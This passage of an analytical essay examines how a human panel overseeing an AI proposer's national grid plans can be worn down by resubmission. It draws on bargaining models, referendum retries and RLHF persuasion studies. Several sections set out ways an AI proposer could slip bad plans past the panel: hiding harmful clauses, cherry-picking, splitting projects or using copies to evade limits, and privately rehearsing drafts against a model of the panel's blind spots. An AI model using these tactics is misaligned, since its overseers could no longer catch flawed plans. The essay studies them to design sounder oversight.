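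*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models. It includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who defended their design by saying that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real evaluators cannot check long documents either. The evaluators in Wen's experiment accepted more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

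The two results are fairly consistent. Rewarding approval produced convincing wrong answers when neither the model nor its judge could see what made an answer right, and mostly right answers when both could. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for the grid, where the proposer understands the plan's effects but the panel doesn't.

### What repetition does to a judge

These experiments measured how a conversation affects someone's views, but a proposer that may resubmit can return to the same nine people many times. In their comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, because the effects shrink so much.

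The earlier model, in which a plan's approval level is its quality plus the panel's error, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each round of contact raises the approval level of the proposer's next plan by 0.2. If the effects last, ten rounds add 2 points, so a bar of 2 works like a bar of 0, and the average quality of accepted plans falls from 1.32 to 0.56. If the rounds are a month apart and 40% of the effect survives each month, the total never exceeds 0.33, and average quality falls only to 1.18. Persuasion therefore builds up much more when proposals come quickly.

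Repeated requests can also make people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer, used to ask permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

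Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

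Many users also gave up part of their veto. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects.

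The comparison with the grid panel is imperfect. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so people seem to look harder at a plan than at a single command. On a panel that usually says no, habit may also favor rejection rather than approval. After thirty rejections, a tired member might reject the next plan without reading it properly. The country would lose good plans that way, but it would not get false approvals.

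Still, resubmission puts some pressure on the panel to approve, because each rejection brings another thousand pages to read. By the sixth version, the members may read only the changes and no longer notice features that seemed strange in the first. They have also spent months on the plan, and another rejection would make that effort look wasted. No experiment described here measured these effects in a panel, so their size is unknown.

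The proposer's concessions can add to the pressure. If a member objected to the cost and the new plan is cheaper, she may feel obliged to vote for it, even if she has since noticed a worse problem. Commitment escalation, one of the strategies in the petition experiments, used a similar tendency by starting with small agreements and moving to larger ones. It raised signing by 20.6 points, slightly more than most of the other strategies.

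Persistence is not always manipulation. Noggle thinks that someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made it clear that they are unwelcome exerts too much influence, but doesn't seem to be manipulating the listener. He does list nagging as a manipulative tactic, and he mentions the view that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance until she forms intentions that don't reflect her values. A proposer is closer to the persistent arguer if it brings new evidence each time, and closer to the nagger if it returns with the same plan and a new summary. People make a complaint similar to nagging about governments that repeat a referendum they have lost.

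### When the rejection was the mistake

A panel can be wrong to reject a plan, and persuasion may be the only way to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's main doubt about a Last Judge was about such mistaken rejections. Suppose the panel rejects an excellent grid because its members think a new kind of battery catches fire easily. If the proposer shows them that it doesn't and they change their votes, letting the proposer respond has made the veto work better.

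There is some evidence that AI can help in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs, though another study found that it could persuade people to adopt them. Persuasion also doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points without making them less persuasive. In the comparison with human persuaders, some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

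As with adding judges, persuasion makes approvals more reliable only if it raises the acceptance rate for good plans by a larger factor than the rate for bad ones. The original panel accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. Even if persuasion made it accept every good plan, its approvals would become less reliable if it also accepted more than about 5.6% of bad plans. Persuasion could help a panel much more if it started out accepting only 45% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If the proposer's explanations doubled that panel's acceptance of good plans, its approvals would become more reliable as long as it accepted fewer than 10% of bad plans.

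Persuasion is therefore most useful to a panel that often rejects good plans. But a proposer that wants approval has a reason to tell any panel that its members are rejecting good plans, and they may find it hard to judge whether that is true.

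## Does the power to keep rejecting win better proposals?

A panel that may vote only once must choose between the plan in front of it and the old grid, but one that may keep rejecting plans can hold out for something closer to what it wants. This is the main argument for resubmission, and economists and political scientists have modelled it in detail for legislatures, school boards and voters. In their models, repeated rejection sometimes wins large concessions and sometimes helps the proposer find out how much the vetoer will tolerate. Records of repeated referendums show that proposers who persist often win approval, though it is harder to tell whether their proposals got better.

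### One offer, take it or leave it

The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of local votes on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and if the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The officials know what the voters want and ask for the largest budget that will pass. They may do so sincerely, as when a school superintendent believes that more money for schools is good for the town.

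Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $1,000 per pupil and dislikes each dollar above that as much as each dollar below it. If the fallback is zero, a budget of $2,000 is no worse for her than no school, so she will vote for anything up to $2,000. The officials ask for $2,000 and get it. In general, if the status quo is 0 and the vetoer's ideal is *v*, a proposer who wants more than *v* can get up to 2*v*.

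If the fallback were $600 instead of zero, she would accept nothing above $1,400. A worse fallback therefore gives the proposer more power. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because voting no would then no longer risk closing the schools.

Oregon's school districts used to have very low fallback budgets, often zero, but from 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared the two periods in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

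By this reasoning, the grid panel starts in a weak position because its status quo is a failing grid. A proposer that wants to build as much as possible could get a very large plan approved in a single vote, even if every panel member fully understood it.

### Holding out for less

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studied a proposer who may try again after every rejection, without limit. The proposer doesn't know which outcome the vetoer likes best and can't commit to future offers. Both sides prefer to agree sooner. To apply this to the grid, let 0 be the old grid and 1 the $50 billion grid that the proposer most wants to build.

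In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to abandon), the proposer makes concessions quickly. If the panel rejects its first, large plan, the proposer infers that the panel probably wants something smaller and offers that, because it prefers a smaller grid to none. The panel expects this, so it rejects anything well above its ideal and waits. If little time passes between offers, the proposer reduces its plan almost immediately, and a panel whose ideal is 0.4 gets about 0.4. A proposer that knew the panel's ideal and could make only one offer would have got 0.8.

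Economists call the same effect in markets the Coase conjecture. If a seller can't promise never to cut the price again, buyers wait for the cut. In the veto model, the panel gets almost exactly what it wants if the proposer thinks the panel might want no new grid. If the proposer is sure that the panel wants at least some amount *l*, the proposer has no reason to offer less than 2*l*, because even a panel that wants only *l* would accept that.

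The panel's advantage here comes from keeping its ideal private. If the proposer knew that the panel wanted 0.4, it could offer 0.8 every time, and each rejection would only cause delay. Explaining a rejection therefore has another drawback besides those discussed earlier, because a panel that reveals the largest grid it would accept lets the proposer ask for exactly that size.

Ali and colleagues show that the result also holds for a committee that decides by majority, provided that the members know one another's ideals and the proposer learns only whether each plan passed. The member with the middle ideal then decides every vote. Bargaining is more complicated if each member has private evidence about how much change is needed, as in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024). A member then has to consider both whether her vote will be decisive and what the proposer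 and the other members would infer from a no.

### An offer meant to be refused

Instead of conceding quickly, the proposer may be able to *leapfrog* by first making a small offer that only a less enthusiastic panel would accept and then holding out for a large one.

Suppose the panel wants either 0.4 or 0.7, and the proposer doesn't know which. The proposer's gain from a grid is simply its size. The panel's gain equals its ideal minus the distance between the grid and that ideal, so the old grid gives it a gain of zero. A panel that wants 0.4 will accept anything up to 0.8, and a panel that wants 0.7 would accept even a grid of size 1. The proposer could offer 0.8, which both would accept. Or it could leapfrog:

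1. It offers a grid slightly smaller than 0.4. A panel that wants 0.4 accepts at once.
2. A panel that wants 0.7 rejects this offer. It expects the next one to be 1, which is as far above its ideal as 0.4 is below it.
3. The rejection tells the proposer that the panel wants 0.7. It offers 1 and never comes down, because it knows that this panel prefers 1 to the old grid.

If the panel wants 0.7 with probability *p*, leapfrogging gives the proposer about 0.4(1 − *p*) + *p* on average, which is more than 0.8 if *p* is above 2/3. A panel that wants 0.7 then gains only 0.4, instead of the 0.6 it would gain from a grid of size 0.8. A panel that wants 0.4 does much better than before, since it gets its ideal grid.

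Whether repeated proposals help the panel depends on what the proposer would have offered if it could make only one. The table shows the panel's average gain in the equilibria that Ali and colleagues construct, if waiting has almost no downside.

| Chance that the panel wants 0.7 | Average gain with one offer | Average gain with repeated offers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
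| 90% | 0.36 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the panel ends up with 0.8 either way. In the second, repetition lets the proposer distinguish the two kinds of panel and get the more enthusiastic one to accept more. In the third, a proposer with a single offer would risk offering 1, and a panel that wanted 0.4 would reject it and be left with the old grid. Repetition therefore helps the less enthusiastic panel in this case and does not harm the other.

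Leapfrogging also works when the panel's ideal could be anywhere in a range. The proposer first offers, in effect, to drop the project. A panel that refuses shows that it wants a fairly large grid, and the proposer then makes smaller and smaller offers down to a floor. If the floor is 0.5, a panel that wants 0.3 gets 0.5, whereas it would have got about 0.3 under quick concession.

The proposer has no good alternative to conceding if the panel might want no new grid at all and, among the possible ideals, smaller ones are always more likely than larger ones. Otherwise, both outcomes can be stable, and which one occurs depends on the two sides' expectations of each other, which Ali and colleagues call norms. The panel gains less by rejecting if it expects the proposer to hold firm afterward, and the proposer gains little by holding firm if the panel expects it to give way.

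In all these models, the process ends once a proposal is approved. A proposer that can keep proposing changes after a plan has passed can be much more powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer facing a group of voters, where each measure that passes becomes the new status quo. In a wide range of settings, including votes on how to divide a budget, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo, even if the voters look ahead. Five members of the grid panel might approve a change that moves costs onto the other four, and a different five might approve the next one. A single vetoer would be safer, because she could refuse any sequence of changes that left her worse off than under the original grid.

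### When the panel can't tell what it is being offered

The most important assumption in the models of repeated offers is that the vetoer knows what each offer would do. Even if the proposer is greedy, she never accepts a plan that is worse for her than the status quo, so there are no false approvals. Her rejections change features of the proposal that she can already assess, such as the size or cost of the grid. A clause on page 900 about a single transformer factory isn't one of those features, so the panel could hold out and win a plan for a smaller grid that still contains the same clause.

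Two other papers relax this assumption. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), the vetoer is unsure which policy would suit her best, and the proposer designs the investigation that informs her. In one case, the resulting policy is proportional to the vetoer's best estimate of her ideal policy. As with the prosecutor's judge, information can't change the average of her estimates, so a proposer that dislikes risk never gains by revealing anything.

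In the main example of *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), the proposer privately knows of eight workable plans. A plan that gives the proposer a gain of *x* gives the vetoer 2 − *x*, where *x* is random and averages 1. About 86% of possible plans benefit both sides. The proposer submits one plan. The vetoer can evaluate it with probability 1/4, and otherwise she knows only that the proposer chose it from the eight.

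If a vetoer who can't evaluate the plan always approved, the proposer would usually submit its own favourite, which would tend to be bad for her. If she always rejected, the proposer would submit only plans that could get past an informed vetoer, so she should approve them. In equilibrium, she approves about 17% of the time. The proposer submits a plan that benefits both of them 84% of the time, but only 34% of its proposals pass. The vetoer gains 0.10 on average, compared with 1.03 if a blind proposer picked one of the eight plans at random.

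This vetoer votes only once, but the same logic suggests that repeated votes could make her position worse. An informed vetoer always accepts a plan that benefits her, so if this vetoer rejects one, the proposer can conclude that she was unable to evaluate it. Unless she learns more before the next vote, the proposer no longer has any reason to restrain itself and may well submit its own favourite plan next. A panel that rejects a plan out of ignorance could therefore receive a worse one.

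A rejection can still be useful if it gives the panel time to study. Ali, Mihm and Siga found that a vetoer benefits when it is more likely to understand proposals, and that up to a point the proposer benefits too, because more of its plans pass. They also describe a "productivity paradox", in which both sides can be worse off when the proposer is better at finding workable plans, because the vetoer has more reason to suspect cherry-picking. The grid panel might face this problem with a very capable AI system, even if most of its plans were good for the country.

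### School budgets and land votes

American local governments often put a measure to the voters again after losing. In Wisconsin, school districts need voter approval to borrow for buildings (capital referendums) or to exceed the state's limit on revenue for running costs (operating referendums). Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Voters Approve Majority of Referenda Even as “Retry” Efforts Increase* (2025) traced what happened after districts lost such votes, counting any new referendum for the same general purpose within two years as a retry. Since 1990, 284 of 350 retried capital referendums eventually passed at least in part, as did 200 of 284 retried operating referendums.

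Luck could produce rates similar to 81% and 70%, even if districts learned nothing about what voters wanted. In the spring of 2025, 17 of 36 retried questions passed. If every retry had that chance, 72% of districts would succeed within two retries and 85% within three, without improving their proposals. In reality, the chances differ between districts, and many districts change what they ask for. Some reduce the amount, drop projects or split a large request into parts. The Forum notes that a capital plan that finally passes typically leaves out something from the first version.

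A smaller request doesn't guarantee success. The Arrowhead district lost a $261.2 million vote in the autumn of 2024, proposed a $136.2 million plan the next spring, and lost again. The Mauston district won on its third attempt after telling voters it would have to dissolve if they refused. This is the kind of threat in Romer and Rosenthal's model, although the warning may also have been true and relevant.

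A 2018 Wisconsin law also made rejection more costly. A district that loses an operating referendum can't benefit from increases in the state's minimum revenue limit for three years, unless it wins a later vote. The Forum suggests this may help explain why districts now retry more often. They retried about half of failed operating referendums from 2000 to 2017, and have retried more than three-quarters since 2018.

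These figures show what passed, not whether the money was well spent. Districts mostly changed price and scope, which voters could see before they voted.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) compared successive budget proposals in 111 Oregon school districts that set their budgets by referendum in 1971, when the law allowed several attempts a year. Voters approved 69 budgets on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and the remaining four on the fourth.

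Officials barely lowered their requests after losing a vote, although the theory predicted that they would start high and come down. Among the 42 districts that lost the first vote, the average request fell from $985 per pupil to $973, a cut of just over 1%. Sixteen districts asked for the same amount, and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their request by more than 2%. In districts that lost twice, the average fell from $953 to $949. Ladha and colleagues estimated how far officials adjusted their requests in response to the vote and found no clear sign of learning, but they warned that there might be too few repeat votes to detect it.

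Since the proposals barely changed, the voters or their situation must have changed. Ladha and colleagues point to a Michigan district where voters rejected a school budget and then passed the identical budget when turnout was higher. The extra voters included many women with school-age children. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though more people voted, which suggests that some voters changed their minds as school closures approached.

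Oregon's voters therefore got much less from their rejections than the model of quick concession suggests. One likely reason is that delay hurts both sides equally in the model. In Oregon, each failed vote brought the schools closer to shutting, and the officials could reasonably expect the voters to give way first. A country with a failing grid would be in a similar position if it faced an AI system that lost nothing by waiting.

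Voters deciding on land conservation have been under less pressure. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 American municipal referendums on protecting open land, held between 1988 and 2012. They compared towns where a measure narrowly failed with towns where one narrowly passed. Chance largely decides such close votes, so later differences between the towns are probably effects of the result.

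Over the next five years, towns that had narrowly failed to pass a referendum held about 0.47 more referendums each than towns that had narrowly passed one, and passed about 0.28 more. The towns that tried again did not systematically revise their measures. Towns that had failed tended to ask for less money than before, compared with towns that had passed, but this difference faded when Gill and colleagues looked only at close results. In the whole sample, 86% of repeat measures kept the same method of finance.

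Even so, among towns that had failed by less than ten percentage points, the margin improved by 10.7 points at the next vote. Gill and colleagues suggest that voters may get used to a proposal, or that the first vote was unlucky and the second was closer to the town's usual level of support. If luck is the explanation, the second vote corrected a mistaken rejection, which would be a reason to let towns try again. The data don't establish whether luck is the explanation, partly because they don't show whether the second measure concerned the same piece of land.

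### Second votes on European treaties

Denmark and Ireland have held the best-known repeat votes. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union (EU), in 1992 and accepted it in 1993. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, and accepted each of them the following year. Atikcan (2015), in *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union*, compared all six campaigns and interviewed 38 campaigners from both sides.

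The treaties were the same the second time, as opponents pointed out with slogans such as the Danish "Not a Comma is Moved". But governments had negotiated additions that answered the opponents' main arguments. Denmark obtained four opt-outs, on the euro, defence, justice and home affairs, and EU citizenship. Ireland obtained a declaration on its military neutrality after the Nice vote. After the Lisbon vote, it obtained guarantees on neutrality, abortion, tax rates, workers' rights and keeping an Irish member of the European Commission.

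The campaigns also changed. Supporters of the treaties told Atikcan that they had expected to win the first votes and had made little effort. In the second campaigns they worked much harder and stressed the dangers of another no vote. A Danish party told voters to make the safe choice because they would not get another chance, and an Irish slogan in 2009 was "Ruin versus Recovery". Ireland had entered an economic crisis since its first vote on Lisbon, so the status quo had become worse and probably more frightening.

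Atikcan concludes that the guarantees and the warnings worked together. Once governments had dealt with the objections, opponents could not raise the same doubts as easily, and supporters could make the vote about the risks of refusing. It is hard to tell how much the guarantees and the warnings each contributed, because there are only three cases and all were successful. Government popularity doesn't seem to explain the change in Ireland, where governments were less popular at the second votes.

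The Danish opt-outs are the clearest example of a rejection improving a proposal by the voters' own standard. The first vote was only 50.7% against (The Local, 2022), but it won substantial concessions. There is some evidence that Danes wanted them. According to ECFR's *Denmark’s Zeitenwende*, they voted to keep the euro opt-out in 2000 and the justice opt-out in 2015. They gave up the defence opt-out only in 2022, when 67% voted to end it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The agreement that EU citizenship would not replace national citizenship became the rule for every member state in 1997, according to UCD's *Why Denmark is voting on its defence relationship with the EU*.

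The Irish guarantees are harder to judge. Opponents said they would not be legally binding, and some of the guarantees addressed fears that supporters had always considered unfounded. A guarantee that a treaty won't change abortion law improves the proposal only if the treaty might otherwise have changed that law. If not, the guarantee may still have helped voters judge the treaty correctly, in which case the first rejection was a mistake that better information corrected.

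Both sides also learned from earlier votes. Atikcan reports that the Irish government's supporters adopted the methods that had worked in Denmark. Irish opponents of the Lisbon Treaty told voters in 2008 that a no would bring a "better deal", as they thought it had after the first Nice vote. A vetoer in the bargaining models reasons the same way, turning down a proposal she finds acceptable because she expects a better one. This reasoning makes a rejection harder to interpret, since a proposer can't tell whether the voters found the plan unacceptable or were holding out for a better one.

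The governments knew which assurances to seek because opponents had spent months telling voters what was wrong with the treaties. In each case, anything harmful that campaigners had missed was still in the text when voters approved it.

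## How many attempts should a proposer get?

A *submission limit* is a simple safeguard that caps how many plans the proposer may submit before the procedure stops. It makes false approvals less likely, but it also makes it more likely that the country gets no new grid. A limit is much less effective against a proposer that tests its plans privately before submitting them.

### Three tries

In discussing the Last Judge, Yudkowsky thought the builders should get at least three tries. Choosing among three options gives them at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, which he was willing to allow. He thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen options, which would give them up to four bits.

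He feared that the builders would pass over acceptable results until they found one that suited them especially well, which he called gerrymandering. The danger in that case comes from the people with the veto, not from a proposer that hides flaws. The grid panel could do something similar by rejecting sound plans until one kept the new power lines away from the members' own towns.

A limit reduces both dangers for the same reason. If one plan in a thousand has some feature, the chance that at least one of *n* plans has the feature is at most *n* in a thousand. Someone who chooses among three plans can therefore make the feature at most three times as likely, whether it is a route that suits a panel member or a trick that deceives her. But *n* has to include every draft that anyone considered, not just the plans that went to a vote.

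Yudkowsky also told builders to rethink their whole strategy after a single failure, because the failure would mean they had demanded too little of themselves. Whether other vetoers should insist on this depends on how often a competent proposer succeeds. The panel in the earlier examples rejects 78% of an ordinary proposer's plans, so one rejection raises the chance that the proposer has only bad plans from 10% to just 12%. If a competent proposer got 90% of its plans through, one rejection would raise that chance to 51% and two would raise it to 91%. Builders who have spent years checking a design for a superintelligence should be closer to the 90% case.

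### What more attempts bring

The table shows the results of different limits on attempts if the proposer learns nothing from rejections. In the last two columns, as before, the proposer has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of having only bad plans.

| Attempts allowed | Ordinary proposer wins approval | Proposer with only bad plans wins approval | Country gets a good plan | Country gets a bad plan |
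|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 53% | 14% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 23% | 52% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 40% | 67% | 19% |
| 16 | 98% | 56% | 72% | 22% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 74% | 26% |

Early attempts add far more good plans than bad ones, but late attempts add mostly bad ones. Going from one attempt to three raises the chance of a good plan by more than 20 percentage points and the chance of a bad one by 6. Removing a limit of sixteen attempts raises the chance of a good plan by only about 1 point and of a bad one by about 5.

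The best limit depends on how the harm from a bad plan compares with the benefit from a good one. If they are equal, the panel should allow 17 attempts. The best limit falls to 12 if the harm is twice the benefit, 7 if it is three times, and 4 if it is three and a half times. At four times, the panel should not consider even the first plan. Three attempts is the best limit only when the harm is about 3.6 to 3.7 times the benefit.

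These figures suggest that limiting attempts is a poor substitute for a better panel. Some plans people might want from a superintelligence could do harm many times greater than the benefit of a good plan. In those cases, even one attempt would be too risky with a panel this error-prone.

### Larger searches

Armstrong faced a similar trade-off when he asked how many possible futures a search should cover. He thought the best of a thousand random worlds was very unlikely to be deceptive, but also very unlikely to be good. Finding a good one would probably require searching at least a trillion. As the search grows, the best world in it improves, but the chance of meeting a siren or marketing world grows too.

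A reader objected that the size of the search doesn't change the ratio of deceptive worlds to good ones. Armstrong replied with an example where one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10¹⁰¹ worlds would include about ten acceptable ones and have about one chance in 10¹⁹ of including a deceptive one. The reader answered that the size of the search wouldn't change the probability that the first world to pass was deceptive. Armstrong then explained that he meant a search that picks the highest-ranked world, where a single siren would beat all the acceptable worlds.

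Each of them was right about a different procedure. As the earlier calculation showed, a limit on submissions does not make approvals more reliable if plans are drawn at random from a known stock and the panel takes the first one that passes. If the proposer ranks its own drafts and submits the best, the number of drafts matters a lot, but a limit on submissions does not restrict how many drafts it writes.

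### Allowing more attempts under a stricter standard

The panel could allow several attempts and apply a stricter standard to all of them. To keep the chance of approving any of a hopeless proposer's five plans near 5%, it can allow about a 1% chance of approval on each attempt, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9%. Statisticians make the same adjustment when they test several hypotheses at once.

A stricter panel also refuses more good plans. Suppose the panel's impressions of good and bad plans follow two bell curves of equal width. If a panel that accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones becomes strict enough to accept only 1% of bad ones, it will accept about 73% of good ones. The table shows the results for the ordinary proposer, whose plans are good one time in five.

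| Rule | Country gets a good plan | Country gets a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, usual standard | 18% | 4% |
| Five attempts, usual standard | 58% | 13% |
| Five attempts, strict standard | 53% | 3% |

Five strict attempts produce more good plans and fewer false approvals than one ordinary attempt. Compared with five ordinary attempts, they lose a few good plans but prevent most of the false approvals.

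The panel could also tighten its standard with each attempt, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on the first, 1.25% on the second, and halving it each time after that. The total chance of error would then stay below 5% however many plans the proposer submitted, so the panel would not need a fixed limit. But by the tenth attempt it would accept only about 17% of good plans, so a proposer whose best idea came late would have little chance of getting it approved.

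All of these results depend on the assumed bell curves. In the earlier model with rare tricks, raising the bar excluded good plans faster than plans with a trick, so a stricter panel could do worse. It is also hard for nine people to aim for a 1% error rate when they don't know their current rate. They could require seven votes instead of five, but that helps much less if all nine members miss the same flaws.

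### Two plans and then a shutdown

Arbital's version of CEV, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors accept or reject the result, sets an even tighter limit. If they reject the first result, the procedure continues as follows:

1. The AI works out the answer again, this time leaving out any part of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if it had unchecked power.
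2. The contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject this second result.
3. If that fails too, the AI shuts down safely, and the builders think again or follow a course they agreed on beforehand.

The builders specify the second candidate before the first vote, so nobody can tailor it to the reasons for the first rejection. The process removes people's concern about being checked. It also keeps voters from thinking that the second candidate or a redesign might be better, so they cannot hold out for one. They should decide only whether a result is too horrible to allow.

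The grid panel could copy part of this design by asking for two sealed plans at the start and opening the second only if it rejects the first. The proposer then could not use the panel's questions, comments or split votes to choose its second plan. If the panel rejects plans without giving reasons, sealing loses very little, because the proposer could have written both plans in advance anyway. If the panel gives reasons, sealing also prevents an honest proposer from fixing a real fault.

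Removing the proposer's concern about the check is much harder. Yudkowsky could stipulate this for hypothetical people inside a calculation, but developers have no comparably simple way to make a real AI system draft plans as if nobody would judge them, especially if they trained it on human approval.

### Caps on competition entries

Machine-learning competitions often limit how many times each contestant may submit. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) explain in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* that organisers do this, and round the published scores, to stop contestants fitting their models to the public test data. They consider the practice far from ideal because it also gives honest contestants fewer chances to improve their models.

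Their experiments nevertheless show why a cap may be needed even when the organiser restricts feedback. They attacked the Ladder, the mechanism that reveals a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. They simulated data on 120 cases with 1,000 possible predictors, then shuffled the outcomes so that none of the predictors was of any real use. The attack went as follows:

1. Submit 1,000 models, each with a single predictor, and note which one last improved the published score.
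2. Keep that predictor, and submit it again in combination with each of the others in turn.
3. Keep the best new predictor in the same way, and repeat.

After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the public test data had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. On new data its error would be close to 1. A cap of 100 submissions would have ended this attack partway through its first round. Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead proposed adding random noise to the published scores, which would let honest contestants keep submitting.

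The attack worked because the test set was tiny and the attacker could submit thousands of models. A human panel will never read that many plans, so a cap of three or sixteen would mainly limit how often the panel's mistakes can let a bad plan through.

### Ways round a limit

A proposer can evade a limit on attempts if the rule doesn't define an attempt carefully. If the panel allows three votes on each plan, the proposer can move one substation and call the result a new plan. Limiting the whole project to three votes prevents this because near-duplicates count toward the limit.

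In 2007, the US Patent and Trademark Office tried to limit how often applicants could refile. Its rules would have allowed two continuation applications, which are new applications based on an earlier one, and one request for further examination. Applicants who wanted more would have had to show why they could not have presented the new material sooner. The rules also covered applicants who filed several near-identical applications. A federal court blocked the rules just before they were due to take effect, and the office withdrew them in 2009.

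The proposer could also split the project, for example by dividing the national grid into ten regional plans with three attempts at each. A proposer with only bad plans would then have a 79% chance of getting at least one approved, compared with 14% for a single national plan. The panel would also never vote on the grid as a whole. Each region might sensibly order its transformers from the same foreign factory, and the panel couldn't tell from any single plan that the whole country depended on it.

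A company could also get around the limit by changing the proposer. If each AI system gets three attempts, five copies of one system would get fifteen. The panel should count the copies' rejections together, because copies draw on largely the same ideas. There is a better case for giving a really different system its own attempts, since earlier rejections are little evidence about its plans. But every extra attempt still gives the panel another chance to approve a bad plan by mistake. Five different systems with only bad plans, making three attempts each, would have a 54% chance of getting at least one approved.

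A panel can deal with most of these evasions by counting every vote on the same need, no matter who submits the plan or how they divide it. The panel would still have to decide which plans address the same need, and a proposer would have a reason to dispute that decision.

### Rehearsing in private

A submission limit is weakest against a proposer that can test its drafts before submitting them. The proposer builds a model of the panel, rather than learning from real rejections, and submits only the drafts that the model predicts the panel will accept. Searching through a million drafts this way can apply about 20 bits of selection before the panel sees anything, and a limit of three submissions does not reduce that selection.

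The model of the panel doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the proposer has only bad plans and the panel would accept 5% of them. Suppose also that the panel's mistakes are systematic, so the same plan would always get the same verdict. The table shows the effect of the model's accuracy in predicting verdicts, which is assumed to be the same for plans that would pass and plans that would fail.

| Accuracy of the proposer's model | Chance that the first submission passes | Chance that one of three passes |
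|---|---|---|
| No model | 5% | 14% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 99% | 84% | Over 99% |

With the 90% model, the proposer would need to draft only about seven plans for each one it submitted. It would need only a fairly good idea of what these nine people tend to overlook, not superhuman ability or a vast search.

If the panel's mistakes were entirely random, no model could predict them, and every bad plan would still have a 5% chance of approval. A somewhat unpredictable panel is therefore harder to rehearse against, although random mistakes also make it easier to win approval by resubmitting the same plan. If the mistakes are random, a strict limit on attempts would protect the panel fairly well. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because the proposer can search for them in private.

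A limit of, say, three attempts may even encourage a proposer to test its drafts privately first, instead of submitting each one to see whether the panel approves it. The panel would then lose the warning that a long run of rejections gives, much as private testing on Chatbot Arena hid the versions that had done worse.

The panel also couldn't reasonably forbid rehearsal. Any good drafter imagines how readers will react, and doing so may help an honest proposer explain its plan more clearly and drop features the panel would rightly reject. The harm comes from choosing drafts because the panel would mistakenly approve them, which an outsider can't easily distinguish from choosing them for clarity.

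Limits still have some effect on a proposer that rehearses, because it learns from real verdicts where its model of the panel is wrong, and a limit gives it fewer of them. The effect is largest when the proposer is new to the panel and its model is poor. A proposer that has already learned from human approval of many other plans, or is capable enough to predict the votes from the start, may need only one submission, so a limit affects it least.

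### The pressure on the last vote

When only one attempt is left, the panel must choose between the proposer's plan and the status quo. This gives the proposer more power if the status quo is bad. School districts in New York State are in this position every year. If voters reject a district's budget twice, the district must adopt a contingency budget, which covers only what it needs to run its schools safely and cannot raise more in property tax than the year before.

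School budgets that voters reject usually pass on a second vote. Heiser (2025) reported in *21 of 24 school budgets pass on revote* that every district that lost in May 2025 tried again in June, and all but three succeeded. Belmont (2026) reported in *New Yorkers back public schools in state’s budget revotes* that 24 of 29 districts won their second vote the following year. The success rate was lower in the past. For *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?*, Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2004) surveyed districts about their votes from 1975 to 1997 and found that voters had rejected 13% of first budgets, then approved about 58% of those that went to a second vote.

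Some districts won approval by asking for less. In 2025, eleven districts that had first tried to exceed the state's cap on tax increases came back with budgets within it, and voters approved all eleven. Staying within the cap also lowered the share of the vote they needed from 60% to a simple majority, so a district with 55% support could have lost the first vote and won the second without changing anyone's mind.

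Other districts resubmitted their budgets unchanged. Germantown lost its first vote by seven votes and won the second with 60.4%. Oakfield-Alabama lost both times. In 2020, Johnstown won 65.4% for a budget that had failed to reach 60% the first time, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Summary of 2020-21 School District Budget Vote*.

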